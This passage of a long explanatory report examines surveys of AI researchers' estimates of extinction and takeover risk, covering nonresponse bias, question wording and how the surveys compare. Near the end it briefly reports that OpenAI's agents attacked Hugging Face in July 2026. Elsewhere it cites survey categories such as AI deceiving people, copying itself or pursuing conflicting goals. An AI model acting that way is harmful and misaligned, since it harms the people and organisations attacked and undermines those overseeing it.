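It's possible to estimate how far opinion moved underneath the jump. The 2023 results imply that between 44% and 48% of respondents across the three extinction versions gave at least 10%. In 2024 it was 51%, so the share rose by somewhere between three and seven percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about three points. The combined mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce. (This assumes that the three versions had about the same share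 of respondents in both years.)

There was probably a small real increase among the people who replied, but it was far less than a doubling. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because AI Impacts invites a new list of authors each time, and a slightly more worried set of people may have answered in 2024.

The median can also stay the same when the distribution shifts a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. The population had changed here too, since the organizers had gone from two venues to six, so it's hard to tell whether researchers became less worried or the newly included ones had been less worried from the start.

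Ten percent may now be a conventional answer, too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the general question. According to the paper, their answers probably echo training data that includes published expert polls, so they are not independent judgments. They are therefore no evidence that 10% is right. But some human respondents have presumably read about the same polls, and may also give 10% when they have no better way to choose a number.

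### Hopes, and what respondents want done

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. For example, someone could put 65% on good or extremely good outcomes, 20% on a neutral one, 10% on a bad one and 5% on an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues also found that 59% of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

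These answers make it hard to sort respondents into people who fear AI and people who welcome it. Many appear to think that very powerful AI could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody can yet rule out either.

This may be part of the reason they don't agree on a policy. In 2024 AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%, but was still much smaller than the 51% who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Either many of the people who gave those probabilities don't think slowing down would help, or they think the benefits of AI are worth the risk, or they don't take their own numbers as seriously as they seem to warrant. The published shares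 aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

Respondents agreed more about safety research. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority than it had. Grace reported 69% for 2022, up from 49% for 2016. Most of the increase therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### When they expect HLMI

Respondents have also come to expect HLMI sooner. In 2016 the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. These forecasts assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific progress.

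ESPAI respondents also estimated when it will be possible to automate all occupations. In 2024, the date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. The date for full automation has also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

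Earlier dates for HLMI don't automatically imply a higher probability of catastrophe, because the question about extremely bad outcomes already assumes that HLMI will arrive, and the general question has no deadline. But a respondent who now expects HLMI in 2042 rather than 2060 might reasonably think people will have less time to make it safe. Answers to the 100-year version should depend more on the arrival date, since an earlier arrival leaves more of those 100 years for something to go wrong.

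### The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers

Another survey of conference authors, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, covered natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. In mid-2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues collected answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. Thirty-six percent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

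The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed that a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war is plausible, not the probability they gave it. Some people would call a 1% chance plausible, while others would want the chance to be much higher before using that word. Agreeing also doesn't commit anyone to a view on extinction, because an all-out nuclear war might leave many survivors. The catastrophe doesn't have to be a takeover either, since a military system that launched missiles because of a faulty sensor reading would count.

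At about the same time, 48% of ESPAI's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, yet only about a third of the NLP researchers agreed that a nuclear-scale catastrophe was plausible. Some of the difference could come from the questions. ESPAI set no deadline and told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, while the NLP question covered only this century and only decisions made by AI systems. The two groups also came from different parts of the field. Some people who would give an event a 10% chance may also hesitate to agree that it is plausible.

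## Do low response rates or question wording inflate the estimates?

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the December 2024 survey did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than others, the published figures are too high, a problem called nonresponse bias. People might also have given lower numbers if the questions had been worded differently, which is called a framing effect.

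Nonresponse may well have pushed the figures up somewhat, but the bias would have to be extreme for worried researchers to be only a small minority. Wording is the bigger problem for anyone who wants an exact probability. Seemingly minor changes in wording have shifted researchers' answers by decades and, in one experiment, the public's answers by a factor of nearly a million.

### What the missing answers could change

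By Portfolio's figures, about 759 of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. They were 51% of the 1,489 who answered.

Among all 19,874 people invited, the share who would have said 10% or more could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%. The low figure assumes that only the 759 people who gave such an answer would have done so, and the high figure assumes that everyone would have except the 730 or so who gave a lower number. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the survey about the whole list without some assumption about the people who didn't answer. The table shows the share under several assumptions.

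| How likely the others are to say "at least 10%" | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| None would | 4% |
| A quarter as likely as respondents | 16% |
| Half as likely | 27% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| All would | 96% |

The assumption that nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to hold the view is stronger than it may sound, because it implies that worried researchers were nearly three times as likely as others to answer. About 5,450 people on the list would hold the view, of whom 14% answered, compared with 5% of the other 14,430. For only 10% of the list to hold the view, worried researchers would have to have been more than nine times as likely to answer.

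(The list was also too long, since 472 of the 2,052 people who replied turned out not to belong on it. If the same proportion of the whole list was wrong, it had only about 15,300 people it should have contained, and the outer bounds become 5% and 95%. This hardly matters.)

In an FAQ from October 2025, AI Impacts argued that its response rate was normal. It cited an older analysis that put the expected rate at about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that got 4%. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. ESPAI's rate also fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Most of the checks described below used the 2023 respondents, so they may be less reliable for the latest round.

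### What AI Impacts checked

The organizers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it included the organizers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so a recipient who knew of them could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sent versions of the invitation with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the versions got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

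People could also have left once they saw the questions. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 left without answering anything. Those 492 could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculated that the medians would still have been 5% even in a worst case where the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question.

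This defense is weaker for 2022. Grace and colleagues report that only 73% of that year's respondents finished the survey.

They also tested whether the $50 payment raises the response rate. In 2023 they first offered it to a random 5% of their list and not to another random 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the survey team extended the offer to everyone. But $50 is a weaker incentive for a senior researcher at a large company than for a student.

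The sample does seem to have too few such people. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, had suspected that the survey would attract more junior people, and these figures suggest she was right.

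It's less clear that this raised the estimates:

- Industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions.
- Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.
- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, so including more of them would probably raise the overall figure.
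- Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people on the list.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the estimates are high just because the sample had the wrong mix of jobs, ages and countries. They can't show whether, among people with the same job, age and country, those who think the subject is silly were less likely to respond. As a rough illustration, if unworried researchers were 61% as likely to respond as worried ones, which would match the largest gap the comparison found, the 51% in the 2024 survey would correspond to about 39% of everyone invited.

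The most useful check is to look at respondents who hadn't thought much about the subject. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. So AI-safety enthusiasts aren't responsible for the 5% median, even if they were much more likely to answer.

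This check can't account for experts who had thought about the danger, dismissed it and declined to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link in its emails where people could say why they didn't want to answer. Only 12 used it, and two of them included objections to what such research might lead to among their reasons. Grace thinks that people who stay away because of their views might make up something like 10% of nonrespondents, though she considers even that unlikely. If they do make up 10% of nonrespondents and would all have answered below 10%, the 51% falls only to 46%, assuming the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents.

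In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", which would be surprising if the sample were full of people campaigning about AI risk.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML to take a survey, and 524 (20%) took part. The survey used the same five outcomes as ESPAI, but the median probability for extremely bad ones was 2% rather than 5%. This is consistent with a lower response rate inflating the estimates, but the 2016 round of ESPAI also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round, and its median was 5%.

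The other survey is an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. That is close to ESPAI's results, but "catastrophe" is a broader term, and the poll could have the same bias if worried researchers are more likely to answer any survey about the dangers of AI.

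Grace has suggested a better test: offering some people much more than $50. If AI Impacts paid a few hundred randomly chosen researchers enough that most replied, and got about the same answers, we would have little reason left to worry about nonresponse.

### People the survey never invites

The invitation list probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, and a higher response rate wouldn't fix that. Those who are invited may also be less likely to respond, since industry researchers in general were less likely to in the 2023 comparison.

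The medians for industry and academia are equal, but the industry median may be a poor guide to the views of people who train the largest models, because "industry" also includes people who work on recommendation systems for shops or scan reading for medical firms. It isn't clear whether including more people who train the largest models would raise or lower the figures. They have financial reasons to think their work is safe, but some of them joined their company because they were worried about AI.

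Mitchell also pointed out that the venues don't include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Many researchers there study harms such as discrimination and may think that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Including these researchers might well lower the extinction estimates.

### Why only 149 and 162 people answered in 2022

Critics of the 2022 survey often point out that only 149 of its 738 respondents answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and only 162 answered the one about loss of control. These figures make it look as if most respondents refused to answer, leaving a self-selected few who took the risk seriously.

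The main reason is that AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so most of the others never saw those two. A random 149 of the respondents will give less precise results than all 738, but there's no reason to expect them to be more worried. With 149 answers, the share of people above some threshold could easily be off by eight percentage points. In 2023 the same two questions got several times as many answers, and the medians did not change. People also rarely skip a question they see. In 2023, 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it.

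Random assignment doesn't fully rule out bias in the 2022 results, because the extinction questions come near the end of the survey and more than a quarter of that year's respondents didn't finish. If less worried respondents were more likely to quit early, the groups of 149 and 162 who answered these questions would be slightly more worried than respondents as a whole. The medians in 2023, when nearly everyone finished, suggest that this effect was small.

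### Do the questions invite alarm?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports objections from several researchers to the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

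Dietterich is right that a headline shouldn't report an answer without the assumption behind it. But only one of the four questions about catastrophe asks people to assume HLMI, and that question had the lowest mean in 2023. So the assumption doesn't seem to explain the high numbers.

The same comparison supports his broader complaint, though. On the question that assumes HLMI, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, while the other questions covered extinction or disempowerment alone. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include nearly all cases of extinction or disempowerment, yet respondents gave them a mean probability of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general question. Asking about a disaster by itself may therefore nearly double the mean answer, though the median was the same on both questions.

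The order of the questions could also affect the answers. Grace replied in 2025 that half the respondents got a list of other AI risks before the survey first mentioned extinction. The list began with risks like misinformation and inequality, but it also included engineered viruses and a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong, so those respondents weren't thinking only about everyday problems.

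Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that its questions about human extinction don't specify a mechanism or make clear what the AI can do or when. Grace concedes part of this in the 2025 FAQ, where she says that it isn't entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents imagine, and that literal extinction may be a small part of them. Some respondents described other, similarly bad outcomes in their comments.

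Vague wording makes the answers hard to interpret, but it isn't clear that it makes them higher. The loss-of-control question comes closest to naming a mechanism, and it got higher answers than the general question. People often find a story more believable when it includes a cause, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. A vivid, step-by-step takeover scenario might therefore have led to even higher estimates, though it could have led to lower ones if respondents had noticed a step they thought was impossible. AI Impacts could test this by giving some respondents a detailed scenario and asking them to estimate how likely each step is.

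Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace more or less agrees, and says people should treat the answers as rough estimates. She thinks they are still worth having because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify treating 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger.

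### Who pays for the survey

Some critics distrust the survey because of its funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

Grace replied in 2025 that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She added that much of the money goes to respondents, and argued that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then introduce the same bias to thank the funders.

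Her reply addresses the suspicion that someone manipulated the results. Outsiders can also check for manipulation, because Grace and colleagues registered their 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized data. But funders can influence a field without any dishonesty, because they decide which surveys get done. A foundation worried about job losses might have paid for equally careful work on unemployment, and reporters would then have a different number to quote. This influence affects how much attention the extinction estimates get, but it doesn't make them wrong.

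### How far wording moves the answers

The clearest framing effects in ESPAI are on forecast dates. The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of all occupations was about 70 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024, and it is unexplained.

Part of the difference may come from the preceding questions. Respondents in the occupations group first estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may make it harder to believe that machines will do everything soon. Also, only respondents who get the HLMI question are told to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

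A simpler change, asking for a probability instead of a number of years, also has a large effect. AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to say how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half to give the probability that it happens within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the raw answers from 2023. In the first group, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the second group, the median chance of HLMI was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. Because the assignment was random, the question format probably caused this twofold difference.

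For the automation of all occupations, Adamczewski found that respondents' forecasts for 2080 and 2100 fell into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average would match almost no one's forecast. He also found evidence that people had cited the HLMI date far more widely than the later date for occupations. When he combined both questions and used medians, the date for a 50% chance was 2073, rather than the widely reported 2047.

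*Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its panel of AI experts, had a similar problem. The institute had asked what share of the panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It later restored the original wording. The two are different because an expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

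None of this directly shows that people overestimate the chance of extinction, but an experiment the same institute reported in 2023 comes closer. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in different formats. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

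The new format changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it's hard to say which mattered more. Asking for a percentage may nudge people toward whole numbers like 1 or 5, but the new format has its own bias, since thinking about lightning first may nudge them toward similarly low odds. The experiment shows that at least one of the formats gives badly wrong answers, but not which one.

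AI Impacts gives several reasons why AI researchers' answers may not be inflated like this. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also give 10%, 25% or 50%, and it's hard to believe that they all mean a tiny fraction of a percent. Researchers are more used to numbers than the public is. If more practice with small probabilities brought estimates down, those who had thought most about AI's impacts should give lower ones. In 2023, their median answer on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about AI's impacts.

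The first two points are strong. The last is weaker than it looks, since people may think about AI risk a lot because they were already worried. The obvious next step is to run the experiment on conference authors, asking half for percentages and half for odds. If the medians were even roughly similar, this objection would be much weaker.

### Do researchers have a number before anyone asks?

Most respondents probably had no considered estimate of the probability of human extinction before they took the survey. In 2023 the median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes to answer questions on topics ranging from folding laundry to the long-run future of humanity, which left perhaps a minute for the probability of extinction. The answers cluster on round numbers and shift with the wording, as one would expect if people make up an estimate on the spot.

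An improvised number can still contain information. Few people have an estimate ready for how likely their house is to burn down next year, but most would give a small number, and those with old wiring might give a larger one. Similarly, a researcher who answers 5% may have no settled view on whether it should be 2% or 15%, but does seem to reject both "this can't happen" and "this will probably happen". People with firm opinions could have said 0%, as a quarter of respondents did for extremely bad outcomes in 2022.

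The wide spread of answers in the December 2024 round is consistent with this. Some of it must be real disagreement about AI, and some must be noise from people turning a vague unease into a percentage. AI Impacts could separate the two by asking the same researchers again a few months later. If someone's answer changed from 25% to 3% when little had happened in between, neither answer reflected a firm belief.

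## What do AI researchers name when asked what worries them most?

In the summer of 2024, five months before the latest round of ESPAI, a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk, such as human extinction or a rogue AI taking over. The most common answers were about people using AI maliciously or badly, followed by misinformation and job losses.

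*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the 3% as a correction to a public debate that tends to highlight extreme promises and threats. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because the team didn't ask them that.

### How the UCL team collected the answers

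The team started with 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before or instead of formal publication. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment. This population is broader than ESPAI's conference authors because it includes people from other sciences who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Of those who took part, 77% worked at universities or research organizations.

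The published response rate of 7.6% seems to include everyone who started the survey. The team analyzed completed surveys from 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those it invited, so nonresponse bias is at least as much of a concern here as in ESPAI.

The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 written responses. Topic-sorting software gave unhelpful results, so the team sorted the responses by hand. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the responses, and the team revised them into a final list of 51. Each response could go into up to three categories. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

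The table shows the eight most common categories, then the five that are closest to an AI takeover.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
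| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came 16th, with about 126 answers, but no category got more than 11%. Existential risk was only about a percentage point behind bias, and it got more answers than energy use and environmental damage combined.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team counted a fear of "Rogue AI taking over" under existential risk, but a fear of handing high-stakes decisions to AI that might not share our interests under alignment and control. The last five categories in the table add up to 12%, though the share of people in at least one of them may be lower because some answers could be in several. Also, not everyone who mentioned "advanced AI" feared losing control of it. Combining categories also raises the figure for worries about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of answers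 mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Some of the answers about misuse could be about extinction. Karanam notes that few respondents said what kind of misuse they meant. A researcher thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus might have written only "bad actors". Others clearly meant something more ordinary. One dismissed rogue superintelligence and worried about how people deploy much "stupider" AI for their own benefit.

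Tufekci and Reisner disagree about what researchers at NeurIPS care about. The UCL survey fits better with Reisner's impression that many developers were thinking about tangible problems. Only about one answer in ten fell into the categories for jobs and existential risk, the two subjects that Tufekci kept seeing people debate. Researchers may, however, argue about extinction more often than they worry about it.

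O'Donovan and colleagues go further and say that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. This is harder to reconcile with another of their results: 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, though, so respondents may have agreed to quite different things. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Since the great majority of believers in AGI also named something else, the low overall figure can't be mainly due to researchers who think AGI will never happen.

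### How 3% and 10% can both be true

In December 2024, the median ESPAI respondent gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance. This is consistent with the UCL result, because the 3% in that result is a share of people, not a probability.

The UCL question asked for researchers' single biggest worry, so the answers can't show how many of them see a real danger of extinction. Suppose that 100 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction someday, and all think it is already spreading misinformation online. All 100 might name misinformation as their biggest worry, so the share naming extinction would be 0% even though the median probability was 10%. If instead three of the 100 were terrified of extinction and the other 97 thought it was impossible, the share naming extinction would be 3%, but the median probability would be 0%.

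ESPAI's ratings of concern help to show how much the format matters. Respondents rated each of a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, so they didn't have to choose between them. Portfolio reports the shares who thought a scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern in 2024:

- 83% for AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes
- 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion
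- 69–72% for dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and for worsening inequality
- 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals
- 43% for AI causing a catastrophe

The ranking was similar a year earlier. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 86% for false information and 79% for manipulation of public opinion, among 1,345 people who rated 11 scenarios.

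False information got 83% when ESPAI respondents could rate every concern, but misinformation got only 8.8% when UCL respondents had to name just one. That low share doesn't mean researchers don't care about misinformation. Badly set goals got 46% in ESPAI, while the nearest UCL category, alignment and control, got 4%. Both UCL figures are roughly a tenth of the ESPAI ones. The categories don't match exactly and the samples differ, but this suggests that existential risk got such a low share in the UCL survey mostly because asking for a single answer lowered the share of every worry.

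Both surveys also found that more researchers are seriously concerned about false information than about AI with the wrong goals, however the question is put. They therefore contradict the claim that AI researchers in general regard takeover as the most pressing problem with AI.

In ESPAI, 26% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance, but only 12% of UCL's respondents named a worry in the five takeover-related categories. If UCL's respondents held similar views, more than half of those who thought extinction or disempowerment that likely must have named something else as their biggest worry, even if all of the 12% thought so too. It is puzzling that so many would do this. Some may have expected the disaster to be a long way off, or to come about through misuse. The two samples may also differ more than they seem to. Or some ESPAI respondents may not really believe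 the numbers they gave, especially if they came up with them in a minute.

A survey that asked the same researchers for their main worry and their estimate of the chance of extinction would help settle this. If those who gave a 25% chance of extinction mostly named hype or privacy, it would be hard to take the 25% literally.

### What each kind of question misses

An open question has the advantage of not suggesting an answer. But people tend to write the first thing that comes to mind, which may be something from the news or their own work. They also can't show that another worry comes a close second or how strong their worry is, so someone mildly annoyed by hype counts the same as someone terrified of extinction.

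Asking researchers for the probability of an outcome makes them all consider it, including those who had never thought about it. This helps show whether they rule it out, but it doesn't let them say that other things matter more. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, which is partly fair, since the respondents aren't experts in forecasting. They also object that its framing reveals little of the diversity and uncertainty in the field, but this applies more to headlines than to the data, which show how widely the answers varied.

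Ratings of concern let people express several worries at once, but nothing stops a respondent from rating every scenario on the list an extreme concern. Respondents also can't rate scenarios that the organizers left out.

### Researchers and the public

O’Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' opinions to be very different from the public's. They compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics. On benefits, the difference was large:

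| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The public and the researchers mostly agreed on harms. When they picked possible negative effects from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

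The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public did, so small differences between the two groups mean little, though O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers based in the UK gave broadly similar answers to the rest. The comparison covers only questions with fixed answers, so the 3% has no equivalent figure for the public.

Other surveys have found the same gap in optimism between experts and the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. But in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public who did. ESPAI found a similar mix of hope and fear.

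### A panel of AI-risk specialists

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

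For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
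|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 17–26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12–22% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15–28% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12–25% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 9–18% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI that can do things like deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. The severity scores are so close that the order of the five means very little.

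The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic measures, only five risks reached 10%, but all 24 were still at 5% or more. The risk closest to takeover is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic measures.

The threshold for a catastrophe in these numbers is far lower than extinction or takeover. Anything that causes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or severe harm to democracy or privacy on a global scale would count. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so the 17% could mostly reflect expensive accidents and can't be compared with ESPAI's 10%.

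It would also be wrong to combine the 24 figures as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their results this way, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, one AI-designed virus could count toward several of the risks. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so the panel's averages, taken at face value, still imply at least a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe within five years.

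The panel isn't a sample of AI researchers in general. To qualify, people needed at least two years' work in a relevant role, such as AI safety or governance, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Some volunteered through a public form, and everyone rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, so they may consider those risks unusually serious.

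The study also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities had one of the highest estimated chances of catastrophe, but only 21.6% chose them. Even these specialists ranked risks differently by concern than by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the top concerns but only 20th for severity.

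### The October 2026 Cybernews poll

Cybernews ran the most recent poll, online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. Most thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society, much as UCL's respondents had.

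They were also worried about AI that improves itself. 30.4% said it was very plausible that such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% said it was somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% said it wasn't plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

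The Cybernews poll is the only one of these surveys that came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it can't show whether the attack changed researchers' minds. Its questions differ from the earlier ones, and it's unclear how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. Even if it had picked them at random, figures like the 30.4% and the 48.5% could easily be off by nine or ten points, and the 9.7% who expected an extremely bad outcome (ten people) by five or six.

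## Do forecasters and safety specialists give different estimates, and who has been more accurate?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The experts have since proved better at predicting how fast AI would improve, though both groups expected slower progress than happened. This doesn't settle who is right about extinction, because the tournament's most accurate short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

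### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters tend to hold particular views about long-term threats. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, many on a specific threat such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised both in teams.

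The institute could reward accuracy on short-term questions once the answers were known. It couldn't do this for questions about 2100, which is too far off, or for correct predictions of extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize. For dates after 2030, it therefore asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them on how close they came. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

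| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
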